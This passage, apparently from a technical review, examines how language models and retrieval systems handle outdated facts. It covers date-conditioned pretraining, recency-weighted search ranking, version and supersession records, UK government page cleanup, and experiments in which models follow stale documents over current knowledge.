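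A model can forget an old crawl yet retain the facts in it. Models trained without replay remained competitive on Wikipedia facts that had not changed, and their performance on a given month's facts often peaked years after they trained on that month's crawl. Later pages probably repeated the same facts. This is reassuring for durable claims that are widely known, but less so for those found on only one page, such as an explanation of how a particular shop handles returns.

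Li and colleagues also chose not to remove near-duplicates across months. A cleaning program that discards new pages because they look almost the same as old ones can delete an updated page in which only a few important facts have changed, such as a refund page where "30" has become "60".

Fabre and colleagues had less success with replay. During the last 30,000 steps of training, they gave their sequential model an equal mixture of text from 2020 and 2025. The model recovered a little of its older knowledge on the multiple-choice questions but got worse on facts from 2021 to 2025. They also averaged the weights of the versions saved after each year, which lowered accuracy on 2025 facts from 38.3% to 23.7% and did not improve accuracy on 2018 facts.

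Li and colleagues mostly measured how well a model predicts text, while Fabre and colleagues asked about facts whose values had changed. Replaying an undated page from 2020 helps preserve the model's knowledge of how to claim a refund, but it also reinforces the 30-day limit. Attaching the date could reduce that conflict, as it did in Dhingra and colleagues' updates. Li and colleagues suggest adding dates to training documents in future work, and Fabre and colleagues call for models that take account of when their data was written.

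### Separate models for separate periods

Another way to keep old and new facts apart is to store them in separate models. Faro and colleagues trained six small models, or experts, each on web text from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. When a question comes with a date, their system, TiMoE, switches off the experts from later periods and takes a weighted average of the others' probabilities.

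In some versions, a small additional network learns how much weight to give each expert. The experts for past periods can stay fixed, so a developer can add an expert for a new period without overwriting the old ones.

On questions about changing facts, TiMoE reduced errors that relied on knowledge from after the question date by up to 15%. Its best versions scored about 3% higher than several ordinary models with around 3 billion parameters. Each expert has 480 million parameters, but TiMoE can use all six to answer a question about 2024, for a total of about 2.9 billion, so its size advantage is smaller than the size of one expert suggests.

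The system did worse on general knowledge and common sense. The best version of TiMoE averaged 49.6% on eight standard tests, compared with 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text. One likely reason is that each expert has to learn knowledge common to all periods, such as grammar, arithmetic and the meaning of "refund", from a fraction of the text, while a single model with dates can learn it once.

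After later experts are switched off, the system still has to determine which of the remaining ones is right. For a question from April 2025 about the shop's refund period, it could still use experts from years when the period was 30 days. It has to learn to favour the newest remaining expert for the refund period while using all of them for the procedure.

### Costs and risks of attaching labels

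Experiments with other labels give some idea of how date conditioning might affect the amount of training data a model needs. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put the name of the source website in front of each document for the first 90% of training and used plain text for the last 10%. They did not penalise the model for failing to predict the label. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average test score of an ordinary model trained on 240 billion.

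The final stretch of plain text was important. A model trained with a website name on every document scored 28.8% on a set of difficult school science questions when the prompt didn't include one. Ordinary training gave 42.7%, and the 90/10 schedule gave 44.1%. A model trained with a date on every document might similarly struggle when a user's question has no date.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) found that including unlabelled examples in training may not be enough to prevent this, in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* They trained small models on sentences from invented grammars, with up to five labels describing the rules behind each sentence. Half the training examples had no labels. The models then had to complete unlabelled sentences.

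| Labels during training | Correct after a 5-token prompt | Correct after a 10-token prompt | Correct after a 25-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| One | 80% | 82% | 88% |
| Five | 0% | 74% | 83% |

A model that relies on labels during training gets less practice at inferring the same information from a few words. Date conditioning might therefore make it harder for the model to answer a short question like "What is the refund period?", which gives no clue to the year. But a date is a single label, and one label did little harm here. A developer can also add today's date to the prompt automatically, which is rarely possible with a label for a hidden grammar rule.

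The benefit of labels depends on what they describe. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with labels on 90% of the documents and spread the unlabelled 10% evenly among them. With full web addresses as labels, a model needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained without labels on 100 billion. Scores for educational quality and labels for topic and format did not speed up training.

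Training with web addresses raised the average score from 46.7% to 47.8% when the prompt contained five worked examples. With no examples, the difference was only 0.2 points. Fan and colleagues also failed to reproduce the improvement from the 90/10 schedule, possibly because they used different data, models and tests. Developers therefore can't count on faster training to make up for the overhead of adding dates.

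In a follow-up paper, *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found that the earlier quality and topic labels had been too coarse. More detailed quality scores sped up training about as much as web addresses did, and detailed topic labels gave a smaller boost. Combining web addresses with detailed quality scores gave no lasting further gain.

Neither study tested dates as a separate label. Some of their models may still have had a little date information, because a news article's web address often contains its date. Dhingra and colleagues took some of their dates from article web addresses.

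How detailed a date is could matter too. The shop changed its refund period on 1 March 2025, so a label with only the year covers two months of the old rule and ten months of the new one. If people mention the rule equally often each month, the year leaves 0.65 bits of uncertainty about which rule a passage from 2025 describes. Adding the month would remove that uncertainty. For a fact that changes once a decade, the year is nearly always enough.

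### Tests at the scale of current models

No published test of date conditioning appears to have reached the scale of current leading models. Dhingra and colleagues went up to 11 billion parameters, but they added dates to a model that had already finished its main training, and they used only news. Zhao and Zhu trained models from scratch with dates, but the largest had 682 million parameters and was trained on about 61 billion tokens of generated biographies, roughly a hundredth as much text as the Olmo 3 collection contains. When they tested a 9-billion-parameter model, they added dated records only after pretraining.

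The larger experiment by Fabre and colleagues used 2.5 trillion tokens of real web text, but it tested the order of the training documents without labeling them with dates. Gao and colleagues tested labels on models of up to 8 billion parameters, using website names instead of dates. Companies that build the largest models rarely publish their full training methods, so they may have tried dates privately.

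Attaching dates to old documents is still better supported than discarding them. A date takes only a few tokens, and both the formula and the small experiments suggest that a model can learn to use it where facts change. Finding out when people wrote the pages is harder, because a crawl date may be much later and can teach the model that an expired claim is new. A developer with a finished model can try this with less compute than starting again, by training the model further on dated older documents in shuffled order and recent records in chronological order. The training should include some undated text, and the developer should test the model on short undated questions before and after.

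## Ranking search results of different ages

Even a model that learned dates in training needs search for anything that changed after its cutoff, and a search often returns documents of very different ages. For a question about refunds, it might return the shop's 2021 page, the 2025 notice and a forum post from last week. The system has to rank these because the model usually reads only the first few. Favouring new documents helps the model find the current refund deadline, but it can push the older page that explains how to claim too far down the list to be read.

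### Does the question need a recent source?

A model answering "How long does the shop allow for returns?" needs a source that is still in force, but it can answer "What is a refund?" from a source of almost any age. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, March 2026) introduced RecencyQA, a dataset of 4,031 questions for testing whether models can tell such cases apart. Each question is labelled for *recency* and *stationarity*. Recency is how soon the answer is likely to change, on a twelve-step scale from "within an hour" to "never". Stationarity is whether that rate is stable. The question of who is US president is stationary, because the answer changes every few years. The question of who leads the Olympic medal table is non-stationary, because the answer can change by the hour during the Games and doesn't change between them.

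The models had to predict each question's recency label rather than answer the question. The best of six, Gemma 3 27B with a few worked examples, chose the right label 52% of the time and was within one step of it 79% of the time. That is accurate enough to separate sports results from chemistry, but too rough for setting a precise age limit. Some of the errors may be in the labels, which another language model produced over repeated runs. When graduate students labelled a sample of 240 questions, their majority choice matched the recency label 76% of the time.

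The researchers also added a short description of the circumstances to each question. For the medal table, this might say that the Games are under way. They conclude that context often harms performance on stationary questions, but accuracy on those questions fell in only 5 of 18 combinations of model and prompting method. It rose in the other 13, with a median relative gain of about 3%. On non-stationary questions, accuracy rose in 14 of the 18, with a median gain of about 14%. Context therefore seems worth adding when an answer's rate of change varies, but a developer should check that it doesn't lower accuracy on other questions.

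Models were also slow to revise a label when the circumstances changed. Gemma labelled 47% of non-stationary questions correctly in one context and 45% in another, but only 15% correctly in both. If its successes in the two contexts were independent, it would have labelled about 21% correctly in both. A system that relied on such labels could keep using last month's sources during a fast-moving event.

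Some questions need an old source. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Optimization for Unsupervised Retrieval*, trained one version of a search model to favour documents from 2018 and another to favour documents from 2021. They scored each version from 0 to 100 on how near the top it placed the right documents.

| Search model | Questions about 2018 | Questions about 2021 |
|---|---|---|
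| Original | 31.3 | 35.2 |
| Trained to favour 2018 | 38.7 | 11.6 |
| Trained to favour 2021 | 23.2 | 42.9 |

The version that favoured later documents did worse than the original on questions about 2018. A system should therefore measure a document's age from the date the question is about, which is August 2024 for the customer with the old dispute.

### Weighing relevance against age

Many systems combine relevance and age in a single score. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses a weighted sum:

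score = *α* × relevance + (1 − *α*) × 0.5^(age/*h*)

Relevance is the similarity between the question and the document, and *α* is the weight given to relevance. The second part, the age term, is 1 for a brand-new document and halves every *h* days or months, where *h* is the half-life. The defaults are *α* = 0.7 and *h* = 14 days. For a question about a past date, the system first removes all later documents.

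Suppose someone asks what calibration means. The search finds the paper that defined the term, which is highly relevant but three years old, and a thin blog post from two months ago. With *α* = 0.6 and *h* = 12 months, the scores are:

| Document | Relevance | Age | Score with decay | Score without decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining paper | 0.9 | 36 months | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.59 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 = 0.94 |
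| Recent post | 0.6 | 2 months | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.89 = 0.72 | 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 = 0.76 |

With decay, the post ranks above the paper, which gains 0.18 from its higher relevance but loses 0.31 because of its age. The paper would have ranked below a two-month-old post when it was only about 14 months old. Without decay, the age term is 1 for both documents and the paper ranks well above the post, which is the right result for a question about a definition.

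Lengthening the half-life also helps the paper, but it must be lengthened to more than three years to put the paper above the post. A very short half-life also puts the paper first. With the default settings of 0.7 and 14 days, the age term is about 0.05 for the post and practically zero for the paper, so the paper scores 0.63 and the post 0.44. A short half-life mainly affects the order of documents from the last few weeks, because all older documents get nearly the same age term.

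*Time-Decayed Vector Search in the Rhythm of TANGO* (2026) compares this sum with a stricter rule that multiplies relevance by the age term. In the example, multiplication gives the paper 0.11 and the post 0.53. High relevance can't make up for great age under the stricter rule, so the rule suits news better than reference material. *Time-Decayed Vector Search* also notes that OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, uses a half-life of 30 days, while the search database Qdrant lets developers choose their own.

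A single half-life for a whole collection will be wrong for much of it. *Not All Memories Age the Same* (2026) instead gives each fact its own shelf life, *τ*, and calculates

freshness = *e*^(−(age/*τ*)^*κ*),

where *κ* determines whether freshness declines early or holds up for a while and then drops. In one example, a doctor asks about a patient's current status. The records contain two cancer treatments that are equally similar to the question, one of which has replaced the other. The current treatment is 10 days old and has a shelf life of 98 days, so its freshness is 0.90. Multiplied by a relevance of 0.8, that gives a score of 0.72. The same records include blood pressure readings and a genetic test result, which clearly should not share a shelf life.

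The decay should therefore depend on the kind of claim needed to answer the question. A definition needs no decay, a returns procedure needs very little, and a price or a top benchmark score needs a lot. Answering one question may require more than one kind of claim. For the customer with the coat, a system could run one search with decay for the deadline and another without decay for the procedure, then give the model the best results from each.

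Even a well-chosen shelf life is a guess about when a claim will expire. By March 2027 the 60-day notice will be two years old and may still be in force, but a new forum post that repeats the 30-day rule would have the better age term.

### How re-rankers use dates

A re-ranker built on a language model reads any date in a passage as part of the text, so it may favour new documents without being told to. In September 2025, Fang, Tao and colleagues tested this with invented dates in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*. Seven models first ranked 100 passages for each of 129 search questions. The researchers then added a publication date to the start of each passage and had the models rank them again. They dated the first-place passage 1926, the next 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the last.

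The rankings changed in all seven models. The average date of the top ten passages moved 0.8 to 4.8 years later, depending on the model and the question set, and one passage moved 95 places. In a second test, four of the models chose between passages that human judges had rated equally relevant. The researchers then dated the preferred passage 1980 and the other 2025, and had the models choose again. LLaMA3-8B reversed 25.2% of its choices and Qwen2.5-72B reversed 8.9%.

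These figures may overstate the preference for new documents. In the first test, the top ten passages always had the ten oldest dates, so any lower passage that moved into the top ten would make it newer. In the second, the preferred passage always had the old date, so random changes in choice between two equally good passages would also count as reversals. Repeating both tests with the dates reversed would distinguish a preference for new dates from random changes. The tested models are also from 2023 and 2024, and the larger ones were generally more stable.

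An, Lee and colleagues found in *FRESCO* (April 2026) that re-rankers made too little use of dates. They collected 3,658 facts that had changed since 2020, such as a footballer's club, and wrote two questions about each. One asks explicitly for the most recent answer, and the other implies it by using the present tense. Each question comes with 51 passages, each with a date. One passage, from a current Wikipedia page, contains the answer, and the others are either outdated or don't contain enough to answer the question.

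The main score is the average of 100 divided by the rank of the right passage, so a re-ranker that always puts it first scores 100 and one that always puts it second scores 50. Qwen3-Reranker-8B, the strongest of 19 re-rankers overall, scored 66.3 on the explicit questions and 58.5 on the implicit ones. The weakest scored about 24 on both. Among the wrong passages that re-rankers placed above the right one, 84% to 98% were outdated. A random ordering could also give a high figure if most of the 50 wrong passages were outdated, so this range is hard to interpret without knowing how many were.

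One of the systems, which used GPT-4o as its re-ranker, put the right passage in the top five for 98.9% of the explicit questions but scored only 49.5, so that passage was typically in about second place. A model that reads the top five results would then see an outdated or incomplete passage above the current fact, so re-ranking alone would not protect it from a stale document.

An and colleagues also tried to improve Qwen3-Reranker-8B. They tested each method on questions about changing facts and on questions whose answers don't depend on the date.

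| Method | Changing facts | Stable facts |
|---|---|---|
| Default instruction | 62.4 | 60.9 |
| Separate time score added to relevance | 77.8 | 40.3 |
| Further training on both kinds of question | 76.3 | 61.5 |
| Instruction optimised mainly for changing facts | 79.2 | 59.4 |
| Instruction that balances the two | 77.7 | 61.0 |

The time score helped with changing facts but lowered performance on stable ones by about 20 points. The researchers had given the passages for the stable questions random dates, so the time score could only add noise. Real dates might do less damage, but the result shows that applying one age rule to every question is risky.

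A language model improved the instructions by examining ranking mistakes, criticising the instruction that had led to them and writing a new version. It also combined instructions that were good at different kinds of question. The balanced instruction gained about 15 points on changing facts with no loss on stable ones. This remedy is easy to apply because it needs no change to the re-ranker's weights.

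### When the collection date misleads

A re-ranker and the model that writes the answer can use only the dates they receive. Some services that fetch web pages for AI systems report the day they copied each page. In October 2026, Oh, Jwa and colleagues tested how this collection date affects answers (*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA*).

They gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page, each with its own revision date and a collection date. In one example, the August 2024 version places the ice hockey player Jordan Harris at the Columbus Blue Jackets, and the July 2025 version places him at the Boston Bruins. The question asks for his team on 16 July 2025, so the newer version is right. In one condition, the newer version had the collection date 16 July and the older one 17 July. In the other, they swapped only these two dates.

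Using the question date as the older version's collection date cut accuracy by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five open-weight models tested on 595 pages. Qwen2.5-72B fell from 77.1% to 28.3%. In most of the cases where a correct answer was lost, models gave the older version's answer instead. The drop was 29.0 to 39.6 points when the newer version's collection date was the day before the question instead of the day after. This could easily happen in practice if a system fetches an old copy of a page today and already has a newer version it saved yesterday.

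Telling the models not to choose by collection time did little to help. In a test on 128 other pages, they still lost 37.9 to 50.8 points. However, the effect depended on the dates being close to the question date. Swapping dates that were months later changed accuracy by at most 6.2 points.

Two of the strongest current models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, were much less affected. On the same 128 pages, they lost between 0.4 and 2.3 points, which is small enough to be chance. On 128 invented records, both models answered every question correctly at high reasoning effort. At low effort, Claude lost 14.1 points, mainly because it gave longer or hedged answers that did not exactly match the expected one.

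Reasoning may account for some of this resistance. Letting Qwen3.5-35B reason before answering reduced its loss from 30.1 to 11.1 points. But Nemotron 3 Nano, which also reasons first, lost 51.8 points. Neither of the two strongest models can run without reasoning, so the study can't show how much of their resistance comes from reasoning.

A developer can avoid most of the problem by showing the model the revision date and leaving out the collection date. Alternatively, a program can select the newest version dated on or before the question date. For questions about the earlier of two dates, selecting the version this way raised accuracy by 15.0 to 30.9 points compared with showing both versions, even when the input contained no collection dates.

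### Recording versions and replacements

A program can choose between versions only if the system has recorded which documents are versions of each other. *VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built around such records. In its example, the programming library PyTorch added a setting called "bias" to one component in version 2.1. If a programmer asks for the setting's default value in version 2.0, the right answer is that the setting doesn't exist in that version. An ordinary search returns the pages for versions 2.1 to 2.5, because they discuss the setting. The correct page is older and less similar to the question, so the weighted sum would rank it lower.

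VersionRAG labels every passage with its document and version. A language model identifies which version the question concerns, and the system searches only passages from that version. The system also compares consecutive versions in advance and stores the differences. The tests used software documentation and amended UK laws, with four different models writing the answers.

| System | Correct on software | Correct on UK laws |
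|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 34.3–57.6% | 20.7–26.0% |
| Search organised by date | 34.0–52.1% | 13.2–32.2% |
| VersionRAG without stored differences | 78.8–87.4% | 64.5–70.4% |
| VersionRAG | 84.2–94.4% | 67.6–74.8% |

Most of the gain comes from the document and version labels. With one of the models, a plain filter on these labels scored 85.5% on the software questions, compared with 86.1% for VersionRAG's more elaborate network of links without the stored differences between versions. Those differences matter for questions such as "When did this feature appear?" The answer may not be on any single page, so finding it can require comparing the version that has the feature with the previous one.

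Organising the software documents by date worked badly, partly because version order and date order can conflict. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day, and the documentation for 3.6.15 is newer than that for 3.8.10. Recency weighting would favour the 3.6.15 pages, although they describe an older version of Python.

These results probably exaggerate the benefit for an ordinary search system. Stuhlmann and colleagues built the test sets themselves, and four of the six question types require the system to track versions. Many documents also have no version label. For example, a forum post that repeats the 30-day rule has none because it isn't a version of the shop's refund page.

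Supersession records work on single claims, so they can cover some of these cases. Yadav tested the supersession rule in MemStrata, a memory system for AI agents, on four sets of 20 to 30 pairs of facts each. This was a vendor's test of its own product. MemStrata correctly answered 95% to 100% of the questions about changed facts, compared with 20% to 43% for ordinary retrieval. When the systems had to give an answer, MemStrata gave the outdated value 0% to 3% of the time, compared with 15% to 40% for ordinary retrieval.

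The test shows that the rule works on tidy data, but it used a weak baseline. The old and new passages differed only in the value, and ordinary retrieval had no information about which came later. A comparison with recency weighting would be more informative.

Xu, a consultant, combines both approaches in SmartVector, which records when each passage is valid and also lowers its score as it ages. Xu tested it on a small set of artificial company policies. The first result was correct 62.0% of the time, compared with 31.0% for ordinary search, and stale answers fell from 35.0% to 13.3%.

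However, SmartVector also halves its confidence in a passage every 30 days unless someone uses or confirms the passage. A technical document starts at 0.85 and drops below 0.15 after about 75 days, when the system gives it low priority. A correct but rarely read returns procedure would therefore get low priority in less than three months. The records of validity would be more useful here without the decay.

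Supersession records fail when the system misidentifies the subject of a claim. *Ground Truth First* (2026), a study of memory systems for AI agents, describes one that filed a permanent allergy under a general heading for the user's state of health. When the user caught a cold, the system recorded the cold as replacing the allergy. An assistant using that record to suggest a medicine could miss the allergy. Recency weighting might have ranked the allergy lower, but would not have marked it as replaced.

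*post-graph-rag* (2026) describes a system that uses the order of the documents when the text gives no dates. A developer lists pairs of relations that can't both hold at once, such as "friend of" and "enemy of" in a novel, and a later statement then replaces an earlier one that conflicts with it. The system discards vague dates such as "later", on the principle that a wrong date is worse than none. Document order works for a novel or a series of annual reports, but if someone uploaded the 2021 refund page after the 2025 notice, the system would treat the 2021 page as the newer one.

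A system that keeps old values also needs a way to present them. *Ground Truth First* found that listing superseded values as separate entries could bring them back into answers. On questions about past values, separate entries led to 72 correct answers out of 81, compared with 79 when the current record mentioned the earlier value in a sentence.

Where reliable records show which documents are current or have been replaced, a system should use them first, because they let it keep an old rule that is still in force and drop a recent one that isn't. It can reasonably discount the remaining documents by age, using a half-life that suits the question. This requires only a date, so it works on collections that nobody has organised.

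### Outdated UK government pages in search summaries

Much of the public web doesn't record which information has replaced which, but search summaries still draw on it. *How we're preventing AI misinformation at DBT* (Di Tunno and Starr, 2026) describes a case from content work at the UK's Department for Business and Trade. A search for the cost of setting up a charity produced an AI summary that gave fees of £40 by post and £13 online. The fees for incorporating a company had been £124 by post and £100 online since 1 February 2026.

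The main government guidance was up to date, but according to Di Tunno and Starr, the summary came from an unmaintained page that matched the search more closely because it happened to mention charities. In the past, hardly anyone would have found that page. GOV.UK, the government's website, had about 700,000 published pages in February 2024 and has grown considerably since.

The Department for Business and Trade's *How AI-ready content can boost policy effectiveness* (2025) reports that visits to GOV.UK from ChatGPT grew by 346% between January and September 2025, and warns that bots can't necessarily tell whether a page is current. The department's *Content isn’t static* (2026) describes a review in which staff tried to establish who was responsible for pages and whether to update or retire them.

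Di Tunno and Starr's team looked for pages that met four conditions:

- Nobody had updated the page in five years.
- It had fewer than 11 views in that time.
- It was guidance or a similar type of page that people expect to be current.
- It had no owner, because a predecessor department had published it.

The team found 150 pages and considered marking them as withdrawn with a banner. They redirected the pages instead, because people in their user research had skipped such banners and they wanted to be sure that AI systems would not use the pages. Redirecting removes the outdated fees, but it also removes any explanation that still holds, unless the new destination includes it. The team made this loss less likely by choosing pages that almost nobody read.

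The team is testing a plan to review the remaining pages at least every six months. A box on each page shows when the next review is due. One reader of the post suggested giving content a "use by" date that AI systems could read, which would work like the end of a validity interval. Another asked whether AI systems can still reach the copies in the National Archives, since the old information could come back through them.

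There is still little evidence that these changes improve AI answers. Di Tunno reports that Microsoft's Copilot wrongly said that a holiday home must have an energy rating of E or higher to be let out. After the department published a page listing the relevant rules, Copilot gave the more accurate answer that the requirement depends on several factors. This is a single before-and-after comparison, and the model or its search system may have changed in the meantime. The department is buying a tool to track which of its pages AI answers cite and where those answers are inaccurate.

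Press releases remain a problem even though they carry dates. Di Tunno says AI systems have taken figures from them after the main guidance changed, especially when the release contained a specific number. Deleting an old release would lose a good record of what the government announced that day. A search system could keep it for questions about the announcement and use the current guidance for questions about today's fee.

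## Answering from an old document

Ranking and redirecting keep some outdated pages away from a model, but it will still encounter others. A user may paste one in, or an old page may be the only one that explains how something works. The model then has to use the parts that still hold without repeating the parts that have expired. In experiments, models often repeat the expired parts, even when they could give the current answer before reading the page.

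### When an old document replaces a correct answer

Ahmed and colleagues call this failure *stale-document poisoning*. It needs no attacker, because the document was correct when it was written. Their September 2026 study uses 317 reversals, each checked against official sources: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. Each reversal has a question, a current answer and a superseded answer, and each answer has a short dated statement supporting it, which serves as the document.

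The *poisoning rate* counts only questions that the model answers correctly without a document:

*P* = (correct answers lost after reading the outdated document) / (correct answers without a document)

If a model answers 50 of the 87 medical questions correctly without the old document, but gets 20 of those 50 wrong with it, its poisoning rate is 40%. The rate excludes the other 37 questions because the model would have got them wrong anyway.

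The researchers gave two small models the outdated medical statements and varied the wording around them. The rates below come from 51 questions for Qwen and 53 for Llama.

| Wording around the outdated statement | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Year only | 37% | 30% |
| Year and the label "most current" | 61% | 34% |
| Year and an instruction to follow the document | 75% | 66% |
| Year, label and instruction | 76% | 66% |

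The instruction was to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's own knowledge. A developer might well include a similar instruction to stop a model from making things up. Adding it to the plain year made each model lose 19 more correct answers and gain none.

Larger models were not reliably safer. With both the label and the instruction, Llama-3.1-70B lost 91% of its correct medical answers but only 17% of its correct software answers, the highest and lowest rates across the four models and four fields compared. In a test in June 2026, GPT-5.5 lost 74 of its 83 correct medical answers (89%), but only 12 of 46 in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy, so its medical result doesn't represent its overall performance.

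Current documents had the opposite effect. When Llama-3.1-70B was given the current medical statements, it corrected all 23 of its wrong answers and kept all 64 correct ones. The models can use documents, but they follow outdated ones too readily. However, each statement was only a sentence long and included no author or competing source. A full guideline would contain more clues about its age but also more text supporting the old advice, so the rates could be higher or lower in practice.

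### Changing only the date

In the tests above, the current and outdated documents recommend different things, so a model might respond to their content rather than their age. To remove this difference in the key experiment, Ahmed and colleagues took 50 reversals for which official sources record when the old recommendation ended. They kept the document, question, two answer options and instructions the same and changed only the question date, from a time when the recommendation applied to a time after it had ended.

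The *applicability gap* measures how much the model's choice changes:

*G* = (share of old answers while the document is valid) − (share of old answers after it is superseded)

A perfect model scores 1. A model that always follows the document scores 0, and so does one that never follows it.

| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
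| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.14 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The two large models switched correctly in only 6 and 7 of the 50 cases when the prompt gave dates alone, but in 47 to 50 when it stated the end of validity.

The poor result with dates alone makes sense. A model that knows a recommendation dates from 2015 and the question from 2026 can't tell whether the recommendation ended in between unless it also remembers the reversal and roughly when it happened. Giving models the end date, such as by adding "valid until 28 February 2025" to the 2021 refund page, would help more than giving them the publication date.

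The researchers also used activation patching to test whether the date information causes the switch. They took the model's internal state at the question date in the prompt with the valid date and copied it into the prompt with the later date. In Llama-3.1-70B, this moved the preference towards the old answer by 7.82 *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, which multiplies that answer's odds by about 2,500. In Qwen2.5-72B, the shift was 23.08 logits. Copying the state around the document's own date moved the preference by at most 0.04 logits.

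Much of this follows from the design, because the researchers made the copy at the first layer, where it does almost the same thing as typing a different date. The more informative finding is that the effect reached the end of the prompt only in later layers, partly through components that also help models compare ordinary dates and numbers. The models may therefore treat expiry as a simple comparison, which would explain why they need both the question date and the end date. This analysis used only 20 questions per model, chosen because the model already switched as expected.

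Models can also label a document's claims as superseded and still follow the document. Llama-3.1-8B labelled all 87 outdated medical statements as superseded. When instructed in a separate prompt to follow the document, it gave wrong answers to 35 of the 53 questions it had answered correctly without a document. But it also labelled 39 of the 87 current statements as superseded, so its labels were weak evidence that it recognised the outdated ones.

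Filtering documents before the model reads them helped a little. With correct dates, a re-ranker that combined relevance and recency reduced poisoning from 61–70% to 53–61%, a drop of 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points. It never put the current document first when the dates were wrong.

### Outdated passages beside current ones

A search often returns both the current passage and an outdated one. Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *HoH*. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from 2024 to produce 96,124 questions, each with a current answer and at least one outdated answer. They then tested three models on 10,000 of these questions. The prompt gave the current date and the date of each passage, and told the model to prefer the latest information. A correct answer scored 1, an admission of not knowing 0, and a wrong answer −1.

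The table shows the average scores, multiplied by 100, when each model read three passages. The irrelevant passages were on similar subjects but did not contain the answer.

| Model | One current and two irrelevant | One current, one outdated and one irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 88.7 | 67.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.1 | 34.6 |

The order of the passages also mattered, but no single order suited every model. With the same three kinds of passage, Llama-3.1-70B scored 79.5 with the newest first and 54.0 with the oldest first, while Qwen2.5-7B scored 6.7 with the newest first and 52.2 with the oldest first. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven models tended to favour evidence that came earlier in the input. That fits the Llama result but not the Qwen one, so developers need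 to test the order on their own model.

Outdated versions of the answer lower accuracy in a way that irrelevant statements do not. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower ones on the same subject. Swapping one irrelevant statement for the outdated version cut accuracy from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and to 87.8% for the newer Qwen3-14B. Every wrong answer repeated the outdated value. However, the updates were invented, and many contradicted real facts (one made Thomas Kyd the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*), so the outdated answer often matched what the models had learned in training.

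Including an outdated value in a model's input can make its answers less accurate, even when the text clearly says the value has changed. Yadav (2026), in *When Old Facts Return*, gave a small model 130 questions about the current values of software settings and similar details. It answered 95.4% correctly when it saw only the current value and 84.6% when it saw text of the form "was A; is now B". A system should therefore leave outdated values out of the model's input unless the question is about the past or the user needs to know about the change.

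Other researchers keep the conflicting documents and adjust how the model chooses each word. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) ask the model whether each document contains enough information to answer. At each word, they combine this rating with how confidently the model continues from each document, then shift the probabilities towards the highest-scoring document and away from the lowest-scoring one. Their method did best in 28 of 30 comparisons, but it got only 12% to 21% right on questions where one current document appeared among outdated, false and irrelevant ones. The model did not receive the documents' dates separately, and an outdated document can look as complete as a current one.

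### Weighing the document against the model's memory

If the model already knows the current answer, another option is to let its memory compete with the document. Jin, Yang and Chen (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, do this with a method called Intent-Guided Decoding. It calculates three sets of probabilities for the next token: one from the ordinary prompt, one from a prompt to follow the document and one from prompts without the document. It then combines them:

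*p*(final) ∝ *p*(ordinary) × [*p*(document) / *p*(memory)]^*λ*

A positive *λ* moves the answer towards the document and a negative one moves it towards memory. Suppose a model reads the 2021 refund page but remembers the 60-day rule:

| Next token | Ordinary prompt | Document | Memory | Final, with *λ* = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.69 |

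The method sets *λ* close to zero when the document and memory agree. Otherwise, its sign depends on the user's instructions and on which source gives the more concentrated probabilities. Trust in the document starts at 30% if the user wants the true answer and at 90% if they want the document's answer. The method also checks whether the model recalls the same answer when the question is reworded. In the clearest cases, it skips this calculation and uses the remembered answer.

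Jin and colleagues compared ordinary RAG with another system, using five models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The other system was 13.0 to 65.4 points more accurate when the document was misleading and 0.6 to 7.2 points less accurate when it was right. Both systems had the same instruction to be sceptical of the document, but the instruction was not enough by itself. In one test, Qwen2.5-14B answered 91.5% of the questions correctly without a document, but only 42.0% after reading a misleading one with that instruction.

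*From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (Jiang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule that favours whichever source, the model's memory or the document, gives its top token the higher probability. When memory was right and the document wrong, this method kept 16% to 33% of the answers correct, compared with 1% to 5% for ordinary decoding. Most older methods do even worse in these cases because they only increase the document's influence.

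These methods are promising for facts that the model knows well, but the tests mostly used substituted answers, not outdated ones. The tests did not include facts that changed after the model's training. In those cases the document would be right and the model wrong, so a rule that favours memory would be risky, and the model's confidence would not reveal the error. The methods also need token probabilities, so developers can't use them with many closed models.

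### A procedure for answering

The evidence supports splitting the task into steps instead of asking the model to read everything and answer at once:

1. Take the durable claims that the question needs.
2. For each other claim that the answer needs, look for the end of its validity. The document may state it, or the publisher may have a version history or a current page.
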